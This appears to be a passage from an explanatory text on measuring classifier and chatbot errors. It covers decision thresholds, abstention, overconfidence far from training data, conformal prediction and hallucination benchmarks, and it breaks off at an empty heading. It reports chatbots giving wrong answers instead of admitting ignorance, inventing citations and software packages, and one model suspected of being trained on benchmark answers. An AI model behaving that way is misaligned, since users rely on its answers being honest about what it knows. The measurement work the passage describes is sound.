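The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a language model should be before it answers. In the same way, the costs of errors determine when a classifier should flag a case. Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, *C*_FA the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FA, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *pC*_miss. Flagging is cheaper when the first quantity is below the second, which rearranges to

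*p* > *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *C*_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging a case is 1/51, or about 2%. A doctor who accepts this ratio should follow up a patient who has a 3% chance of being ill.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits and the amounts vary from case to case. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if the probability is above 4%.

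Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either missed cases or false alarms and increases the other. The table shows this for a hypothetical classifier applied to 10,000 items, of which 1% are real cases. The scores of the real cases and of the other items follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above | Missed cases (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
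|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 9% | 56 | 158 |
| 50 | 2% | 26 | 890 |

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy misses 90 of the 100 real cases. Plotting sensitivity against the rate of false alarms for every threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which *Cost Curves* (2006) recommends over any single-number summary. Choosing a threshold only selects a point on this curve, so developers need a classifier with a better curve to reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

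### What a changed base rate does

The rule requires a correct *p*, which depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are correct at a base rate of π₀ and a hospital uses it where the base rate is π. Elkan shows how to correct them with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

If the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, all odds increase 11-fold. A case just below the 2% threshold then has a true probability of about 18%, but the system still does not flag it. At the old threshold, the classifier in the table would miss 255 of 1,000 real cases and raise 809 false alarms. With the threshold corrected, it would miss 32 and raise about 3,990. If each miss counts as 50 false alarms, the correction reduces the total from the equivalent of about 13,600 false alarms to 5,600. If the base rate instead falls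 from 10% to 1%, the system overstates probabilities. A case it puts at 2% then has a true probability of about 0.2%, and at the threshold there are about 550 false alarms for every real case.

This correction assumes that real cases look the same in both places, as do non-cases, and that only their proportions differ. The assumption fails for the children's X-rays described earlier, because a classifier trained on adults can label a healthy child's heart as enlarged. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider the assumption reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same signs but varies in frequency. They also point out that a classifier needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. If the future base rate could lie anywhere in a range, the probabilities must be accurate across the corresponding range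 of scores. The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary, does not measure this accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### The option to abstain

Some systems can abstain, referring a case to a person instead of flagging or clearing it. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for such systems in papers of 1957 and 1970. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *r*, answering has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of being wrong is below *r*. The system should answer only if its most probable label has a probability above 1 − *r*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and *r* = 0.2, in which the system flags cases with a probability of being positive above 80%, clears those below 20% and abstains in between.

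When errors have unequal costs, the range of probabilities in which a system should abstain is lopsided. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 50 and review by a person costs 0.5. The system should clear cases with a probability below 1%, flag those above 50% and refer the rest to a person. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that this never happens in practice.

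El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from examples. They plotted coverage, the share of cases the system answers, against *selective risk*, its error rate on those cases. An ordinary classifier, which answers every case, lies at one end of this *risk–coverage curve*. A classifier that never makes an error lies at the other end, and they investigated what share of cases it could answer.

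Their method keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood value exceeds some unknown limit. In the training data, everyone below 4 is healthy, everyone above 6 is ill and nobody is in between. Any limit from 4 to 6 fits, so the method answers below 4 and above 6 and abstains in the gap. No other method that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, it may not shrink this way. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, some distributions of inputs force an error-free system to abstain on everything.

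The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Under these assumptions, a distribution shift that leaves the true rule unchanged can lower coverage but cannot cause an error. Developers of medical classifiers can rarely make these assumptions, so most systems use a confidence score instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to use labelled examples to choose a threshold for that score so that, with high probability, selective risk stays below a target. The guarantee applies to new cases from the same distribution.

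How well this works depends on how well the score ranks the cases. With a perfect ranking, the skin program of Lee and colleagues could have answered 96 of its 100 photographs without an error, but it answered 94 and made two errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces such shortfalls to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model that is too simple, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

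They also show why better calibration may not help. *Temperature scaling*, the most widely used correction, divides a model's scores by a constant before the software converts them to probabilities. This barely changes the ranking, so the system abstains on nearly the same cases. In tests with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks changed the ranking and reduced the shortfall.

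### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this follows from the design of a common type of network, built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

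When an input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually enters a region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes share the highest rate, which happens for almost no inputs, the gap between the top class's score and the others grows without limit.

Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes and a difference of *d*, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If *d* = 2α, confidence is 88% at α = 1, 98% at α = 2 and 99.9999998% at α = 10. The calculation does not depend on whether the network has seen a similar input.

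Temperature scaling does not fix this. Dividing the scores by 4 reduces the confidence at α = 1 to 62%, but at α = 10 it is still 99.3%, and it approaches 100% as α grows further. Developers choose the divisor using familiar data, which contain no information about how the scores behave far away. Abstaining when confidence is low does not help either, because the distant input has a higher confidence than the familiar inputs the system is supposed to answer.

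Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by scaling up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum and the scaled images exceeded it. But when the researchers brought the images back within the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Training the networks to be uncertain about noise reduced this share to 0% for digits and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, though it was still 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers. Scaling the images up far enough still made all of these networks overconfident.

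*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) shows that the argument also holds when only some of the inputs grow. In a model that predicts the course of a disease, one such input could be how far ahead the model predicts.

Other designs limit confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that networks based on similarity to the training examples assign almost equal probability to each class for inputs far from those examples. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces a network's fixed weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. With two classes, confidence far from the data then approaches a limit below 100%, although according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), that limit need not be the ideal 50%. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees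 Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek and Whittle (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, keeps the outputs of an infinitely wide network bounded. Bounded outputs can still produce misplaced confidence, since a difference of only 6 between the outputs for two classes corresponds to 99.8% confidence.

Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, contain layer normalisation and other operations that are not piecewise linear, so the ReLU theorem does not apply to them directly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for one class of transformers. In these transformers, a highly confident prediction on one input implies failures on others, and perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, may not reveal them.

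### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

If confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could reject them first, as the gate in the radiology product does. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. It is difficult because developers have examples of familiar inputs but can't collect examples of everything else. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if one method, given enough examples, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

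Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if they may overlap with familiar ones without restriction. The best treatment of an ambiguous input depends on how often such inputs are unfamiliar, and the training data contain no information about that. Even when overlap is ruled out, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere, but they identify favourable conditions, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

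Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples required vary with the data. They found that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough, because infinitely many boundaries between the two fit any finite set of examples. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The task becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Such a gap is plausible between chest X-rays and a picture of an apple, but much less so between children and adults, since children's bodies change gradually.

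Many detectors reduce each input to one number, which discards information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a proof that, for almost any way of computing that number, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same values. For instance, a detector based on average brightness would accept any picture with the right average brightness, whatever the picture showed.

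*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses another problem, which arises when a detector is updated after release. Suppose a detector rejects the 5% of familiar inputs that score highest for strangeness, and after release it starts rejecting 14.5% of all inputs. The patients may have changed in a harmless way, or 10% of the inputs may now be unfamiliar, with scores distributed like those of the strangest 5% of familiar ones. Both changes can produce the same scores, so a method that adjusts the threshold without labelled cases must respond to both in the same way. If it keeps false alarms at 5% when the change is harmless, it will catch only about 34% of the unfamiliar inputs when they are present, whereas the original threshold would have caught them all.

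### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with the set made large enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. Statisticians call this rate coverage, but that word can also mean the share of inputs that a system answers, so *inclusion rate* is a clearer term. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the most common version, which sets aside some labelled cases for calibration.

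Suppose a hospital wants an inclusion rate of 90% and has 99 calibration cases. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, and takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7, as the cut-off. For a new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − ε)(*n* + 1) rounded up.

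If the new patient comes from the same population, the patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data, though a poor model produces longer lists. The only requirement is *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

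The rate is an average over patients. If 10% of patients are children, a system could achieve 90% by including the correct answer for every adult and no child. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they define in advance, but without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for every combination of patient characteristics unless it returns prediction sets too large to be useful.

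A distribution shift breaks the counting argument, because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take each place. If the shift is small, so is the loss. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states a simple bound:

inclusion rate ≥ 1 − ε − ρ,

where ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. With a target of 90% and ρ = 0.05, the rate is at least 85%. With ρ = 0.9, the bound guarantees nothing.

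### Guarantees that allow for shift

Later methods preserve more of the guarantee when developers know something about the shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. It weights each calibration case by how much more or less common similar inputs have become. If children make up 10% of the calibration cases but half of the new patients, each child's score counts nine times as much as an adult's. The method can't correct for the shift if the calibration cases include no children.

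The weights must be known or well estimated. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) widens the predictions to allow for errors in estimated weights. For data that drift over time, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) can give recent cases more weight, which reduces the loss without a model of the drift. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) achieves the target for every shift in a family the developer specifies beforehand, as long as only the inputs shift. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to shifts that also change the relation between inputs and answers.

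Some methods use unlabelled cases from the new setting. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the classifier's predictions as provisional labels for these cases and derive a minimum inclusion rate. The minimum depends on the classifier's error on the original data and on the size of the shift, which they assume is limited. In their experiments, the method reduced the damage from shift but returned larger sets.

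When the shift is arbitrary and unknown, a weaker guarantee is still possible. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that achieves the target on average over a long stream of cases. It enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a success, so it needs the correct answer after each prediction. A system could also meet a 90% target without being useful, by listing every possible diagnosis for nine out of every ten patients and none for the tenth.

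A hospital cannot use these theorems to determine how large its own shift is or whether its unfamiliar inputs lie far from the familiar ones. Detecting a shift also doesn't show whether the prediction sets still work. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, reports inclusion rates between 12% and 100% across prediction tasks whose rates had mostly been near the 90% target in validation. Statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they could not identify the tasks where the sets had failed. As with sensitivity, measuring the inclusion rate in a new setting requires correct answers for a sample of cases from that setting.

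## Tests that count invented facts

None of these theorems gives the rate at which a particular chatbot invents facts. Researchers measure that rate by asking the chatbot questions whose answers they already know. In a *closed-book* test, the model has no search engine, documents or other tools, so its answers depend on what it learned in training.

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to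 ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because several cases fitted the original wording. It removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of the source rather than the programming language. The team also tried every question on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult.

Under the instructions, the model should give only the answer, and admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A *grader model*, a language model that labels other models' outputs, then compares each answer with the reference and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.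 Some rules are strict. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, "1.5" is incorrect. A reply that the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers, counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, partially correctly, incorrectly and not at all. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

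- accuracy = *c*
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It uses the scoring rule from the mathematical argument above, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

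When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a weakness of the score and suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5. The table shows how four of the models would have scored under other penalties. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and net score.

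| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 (net score) | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −50 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5, but it scores higher than GPT-5 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and leads all four models with a penalty of 3. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, none of the four was worth relying on for questions this hard.

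The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

### From 4.8 to 67

Current scores are much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and on 57% of those (12/21) it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%.

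A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that refused every question would score 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on nine. Its hallucination rate is 57%, because 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right were answered wrongly. If it then learns the answers to five of the nine, the rate rises to 75%, or 12 of 16, although it has made no new errors. This also affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose about 0.9 for hallucination, so its overall score would fall by about 0.4 points.

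The scores of 4.8 and 67 come from different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1 of the test, which came out in October 2026. The company removed questions that no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had published, then added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Removing easy questions lowers a score even if the model stays the same. A model with 80 correct and 12 wrong answers out of 100 has a net score of 68. If the company drops 40 questions that the model answered correctly, the model has 40 correct and 12 wrong answers out of 60, and its net score falls to 47. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change of questions cannot explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

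Much of the progress has come from higher accuracy, which is separate from abstaining when a model lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out in April, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 6%. With the same accuracy but Opus 4.7's hallucination rate, its net score of about 20 would have doubled.

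### A test that tells models to guess

AA-Omniscience encourages models to abstain, but other tests encourage them to guess. Google made SimpleQA Verified by selecting 1,000 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting reference answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, this research group runs the test and, since August 2026, has told models that the questions are a guessing game with no penalty for errors.

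Epoch AI made this change because models differed in how often they declined to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A ranking by accuracy therefore reflected each model's willingness to guess as well as its knowledge. The new instruction cut the average share of unanswered questions from 15% to under 1%. The scores now better measure what models know. But because the instruction asked models to guess, a wrong answer is no longer evidence that a model would present a guess as fact.

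Google scores the same questions by taking the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the first share and *m* is the share of questions attempted, the score is 2*c*/(1 + *m*). A model with 50% correct, 20% wrong and 30% unanswered scores 100/170, or 59%. Another guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 29% here. Google's score therefore discourages wild guesses but rewards many guesses that would lower a net score.

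### Checking a summary against its source

Vectara, a software company, tests whether models are faithful to a document they have been given, which closed-book questions don't measure. It has models summarise documents and uses an evaluation model to judge whether each summary is consistent with its source, so even a true statement can count as an error if it isn't in the source. Vectara's leaderboard also lists how often each model produced a summary and how long its summaries were, because a model that declines difficult documents or writes very little has fewer chances to invent facts. Vectara later introduced a larger, harder set of documents to keep up with newer models.

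A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. AA-Omniscience gives the model no document to consult, so its net score there is of little use to someone who wants a chatbot to summarise contracts.

### Web search, citations and follow-up questions

Short questions become easy once a model can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with search already answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Since about 3% of the original test's questions may be faulty, there was hardly any room for improvement. So they built a harder test from 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, except on programming questions.

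To check the answers, a program divides them into individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads it in full, including PDF files. A claim fails if its source does not exist, is cited with the wrong details or does not support the claim. The last kind of failure is harder for a reader to notice. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

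The table gives the share of failed claims for the first three subjects and, for programming, the share of answers with at least one invented software element.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
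| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues found that search reduced missing or incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Claims that their source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but remained far more common than faulty references. The researchers suggest this is because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details usually appear only in the full text, often a PDF that the models could not open from a link. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic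 pages, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer of a conversation reappeared in later ones. As the conversation went on, the failure rate rose in the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions there were narrower than the opening ones. More reasoning did not reliably lower the failure rate. In law, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most.

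These rates measure how often claims lack support from the cited source, not how often they are false. A true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, and without search the model has to produce its references from memory. The automatic checker is also imperfect. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The checker agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content judgements, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. If all the checker's disagreements went in one direction, the rate of unsupported claims could be off by 12 percentage points. Nobody did the same comparison for law or medicine.

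In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, and invented details more often about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think that a few traces of an obscure item in the training data are enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, a test that asks only about non-existent things will make models look more cautious than they are with rare but real ones.

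### Invented software packages

Programmers seldom cite sources, so HalluHard checks code for things that do not exist. There are three types of error:

- an instruction to install an invented package, such as "pandas-pro"
- an attempt to import something that a real package doesn't contain, such as "dataframe" from the NumPy library
- a call to an invented function, or to a real function with an invented option, such as asking Python's standard JSON reader to ignore comments

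The test covers Python, Scala, R and Elixir, and an answer fails if it contains any of these errors. Such errors are easy to make on some questions. For example, one asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol for keeping a cluster of computers synchronised, and a model that can name only three may invent two more. Models invented functions and options more often than packages or imports. As with references, they got the name right more often than the details.

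For programming, an answer with one invented function counts the same as an answer with ten. The other subjects are scored claim by claim, so their figures can't be compared directly with the programming figures, although the published average combines them.

### No credit for work with an invented fact

A net score lets a correct answer make up for a wrong one, which is unrealistic for work that must be usable as a whole. Perfect citations elsewhere would not have improved the court brief that cited non-existent decisions. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, does not let correct work make up for an important invented fact. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and three grader models check each document against a list of requirements. If two of the three find that the document meets every requirement, it earns two-thirds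 of a point. But if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important statement that the task's source documents do not support, it earns nothing.

The resulting score is closer to what a law firm needs to know than a count of errors per claim. It is less useful for measuring how often models invent facts, because a document also gets no credit if all three graders find a requirement unmet.

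### Consistency on easy questions

All of these tests use difficult material, and most ask each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answers each question six times, without tools.

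The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The main score is much stricter. It is the probability that a model succeeds on all four tries at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 tries in total. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is only 5/15, or one in three. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Differences between models were also larger on this score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

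GPT-6.2 Astra was 97.8% accurate. If its errors were independent, it would have answered correctly on all 16 tries about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Giving it four tries and counting any success raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so asking again after a wrong answer would almost never have produced the right one. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Comparing two answers to the same question, as in the open-rubric experiment, can expose errors on questions that a model sometimes gets right, but it exposes errors on questions that the model never gets right only if the wrong answers differ.

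A grader model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the tested model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise, such as when it gave the usual solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

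Most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. The grader found some doubt in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. A second grader also found doubt most often in Anthropic's models, but in 26% of their wrong answers. Nobody checked the correct answers for doubt, so it is unknown whether answers that expressed doubt were more likely to be wrong.

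Four people answered each original question, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them solved. On the questions in the final test, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. The researchers did not test people for consistency.

### Why the rankings differ

Claude Fable 5.2 is first on AA-Omniscience and ninth of 18 on Humanity's First Exam. AA-Omniscience rewards recall of specialist facts, and a model loses no points by abstaining. Humanity's First Exam requires little specialist knowledge, relies heavily on pictures and counts a refusal as a failure. Refusals explain little of Fable's lower rank, since counting them and other missing answers as correct would move it up by only one place. Fable scored 62.4% on the exam's visual tasks, against 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone making a single ranking of models by "hallucination"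 would have to decide how much weight to give each of these abilities.

Grader errors also affect results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for several of its tests in August, it reported slightly higher scores, which it attributed to more robust grading. Kelly and colleagues had another model review the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it judged that only 3% might be right. That review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. If a model appears to be wrong on 2.2% of tries, but the grader also accepts one wrong answer in every hundred tries, the test misses nearly a third of the model's errors.

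*Contamination* occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can repeat answers it would not otherwise know. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on questions and answers from SimpleQA Verified. To limit the problem, Artificial Analysis and Kelly's team each publish a sample of their questions and keep the rest private. When AA-Omniscience v1.1 came out, net scores on its public and private parts differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so the two parts were about equally difficult. If a later model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason.

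The choice of questions affects the error rates most. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel failed it, and AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA also use questions chosen for their difficulty. The rates are therefore higher than a user would see on a random sample of everyday questions. The questions can also favour some models over others. A question chosen because GPT-4 failed it puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

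Keeping the questions that models fail also collects questions with faulty reference answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 49 sound questions and appears to fail the 20 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up 2% of the draft but 29% of the failures. After Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard, they audited the remaining 251 families and discarded 115 for ambiguous wording or pictures, incorrect reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems.

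## Tests that count missed cases

Nobody follows up the cases that a system doesn't flag, so a test for missed cases has to start from cases that researchers already know are real. Researchers have four main ways to get such cases.

The simplest way to get cases with known answers is to write them. Researchers describe an imaginary patient (a *vignette*) and decide in advance what the right answer is. They can include dangerous conditions that are rare in practice and change one detail at a time, but the right answer depends on their own judgement, and real patients seldom describe themselves so clearly. Researchers can also plant errors, for example by changing the dose in 50 of 1,000 prescriptions and counting how many of those 50 the system flags. They then know for certain which errors they planted, although natural errors may be harder to spot. Expert re-reading, as in the test on children's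 chest X-rays, uses real cases, but a finding that both the software and the expert overlook counts as a correct rejection. Finally, researchers can follow people until a missed disease becomes apparent, which takes years and many participants.

Tests with written or planted cases give little information about positive predictive value, because the cases to be detected are usually far more common in these tests than in ordinary use.

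### The ChatGPT Health study

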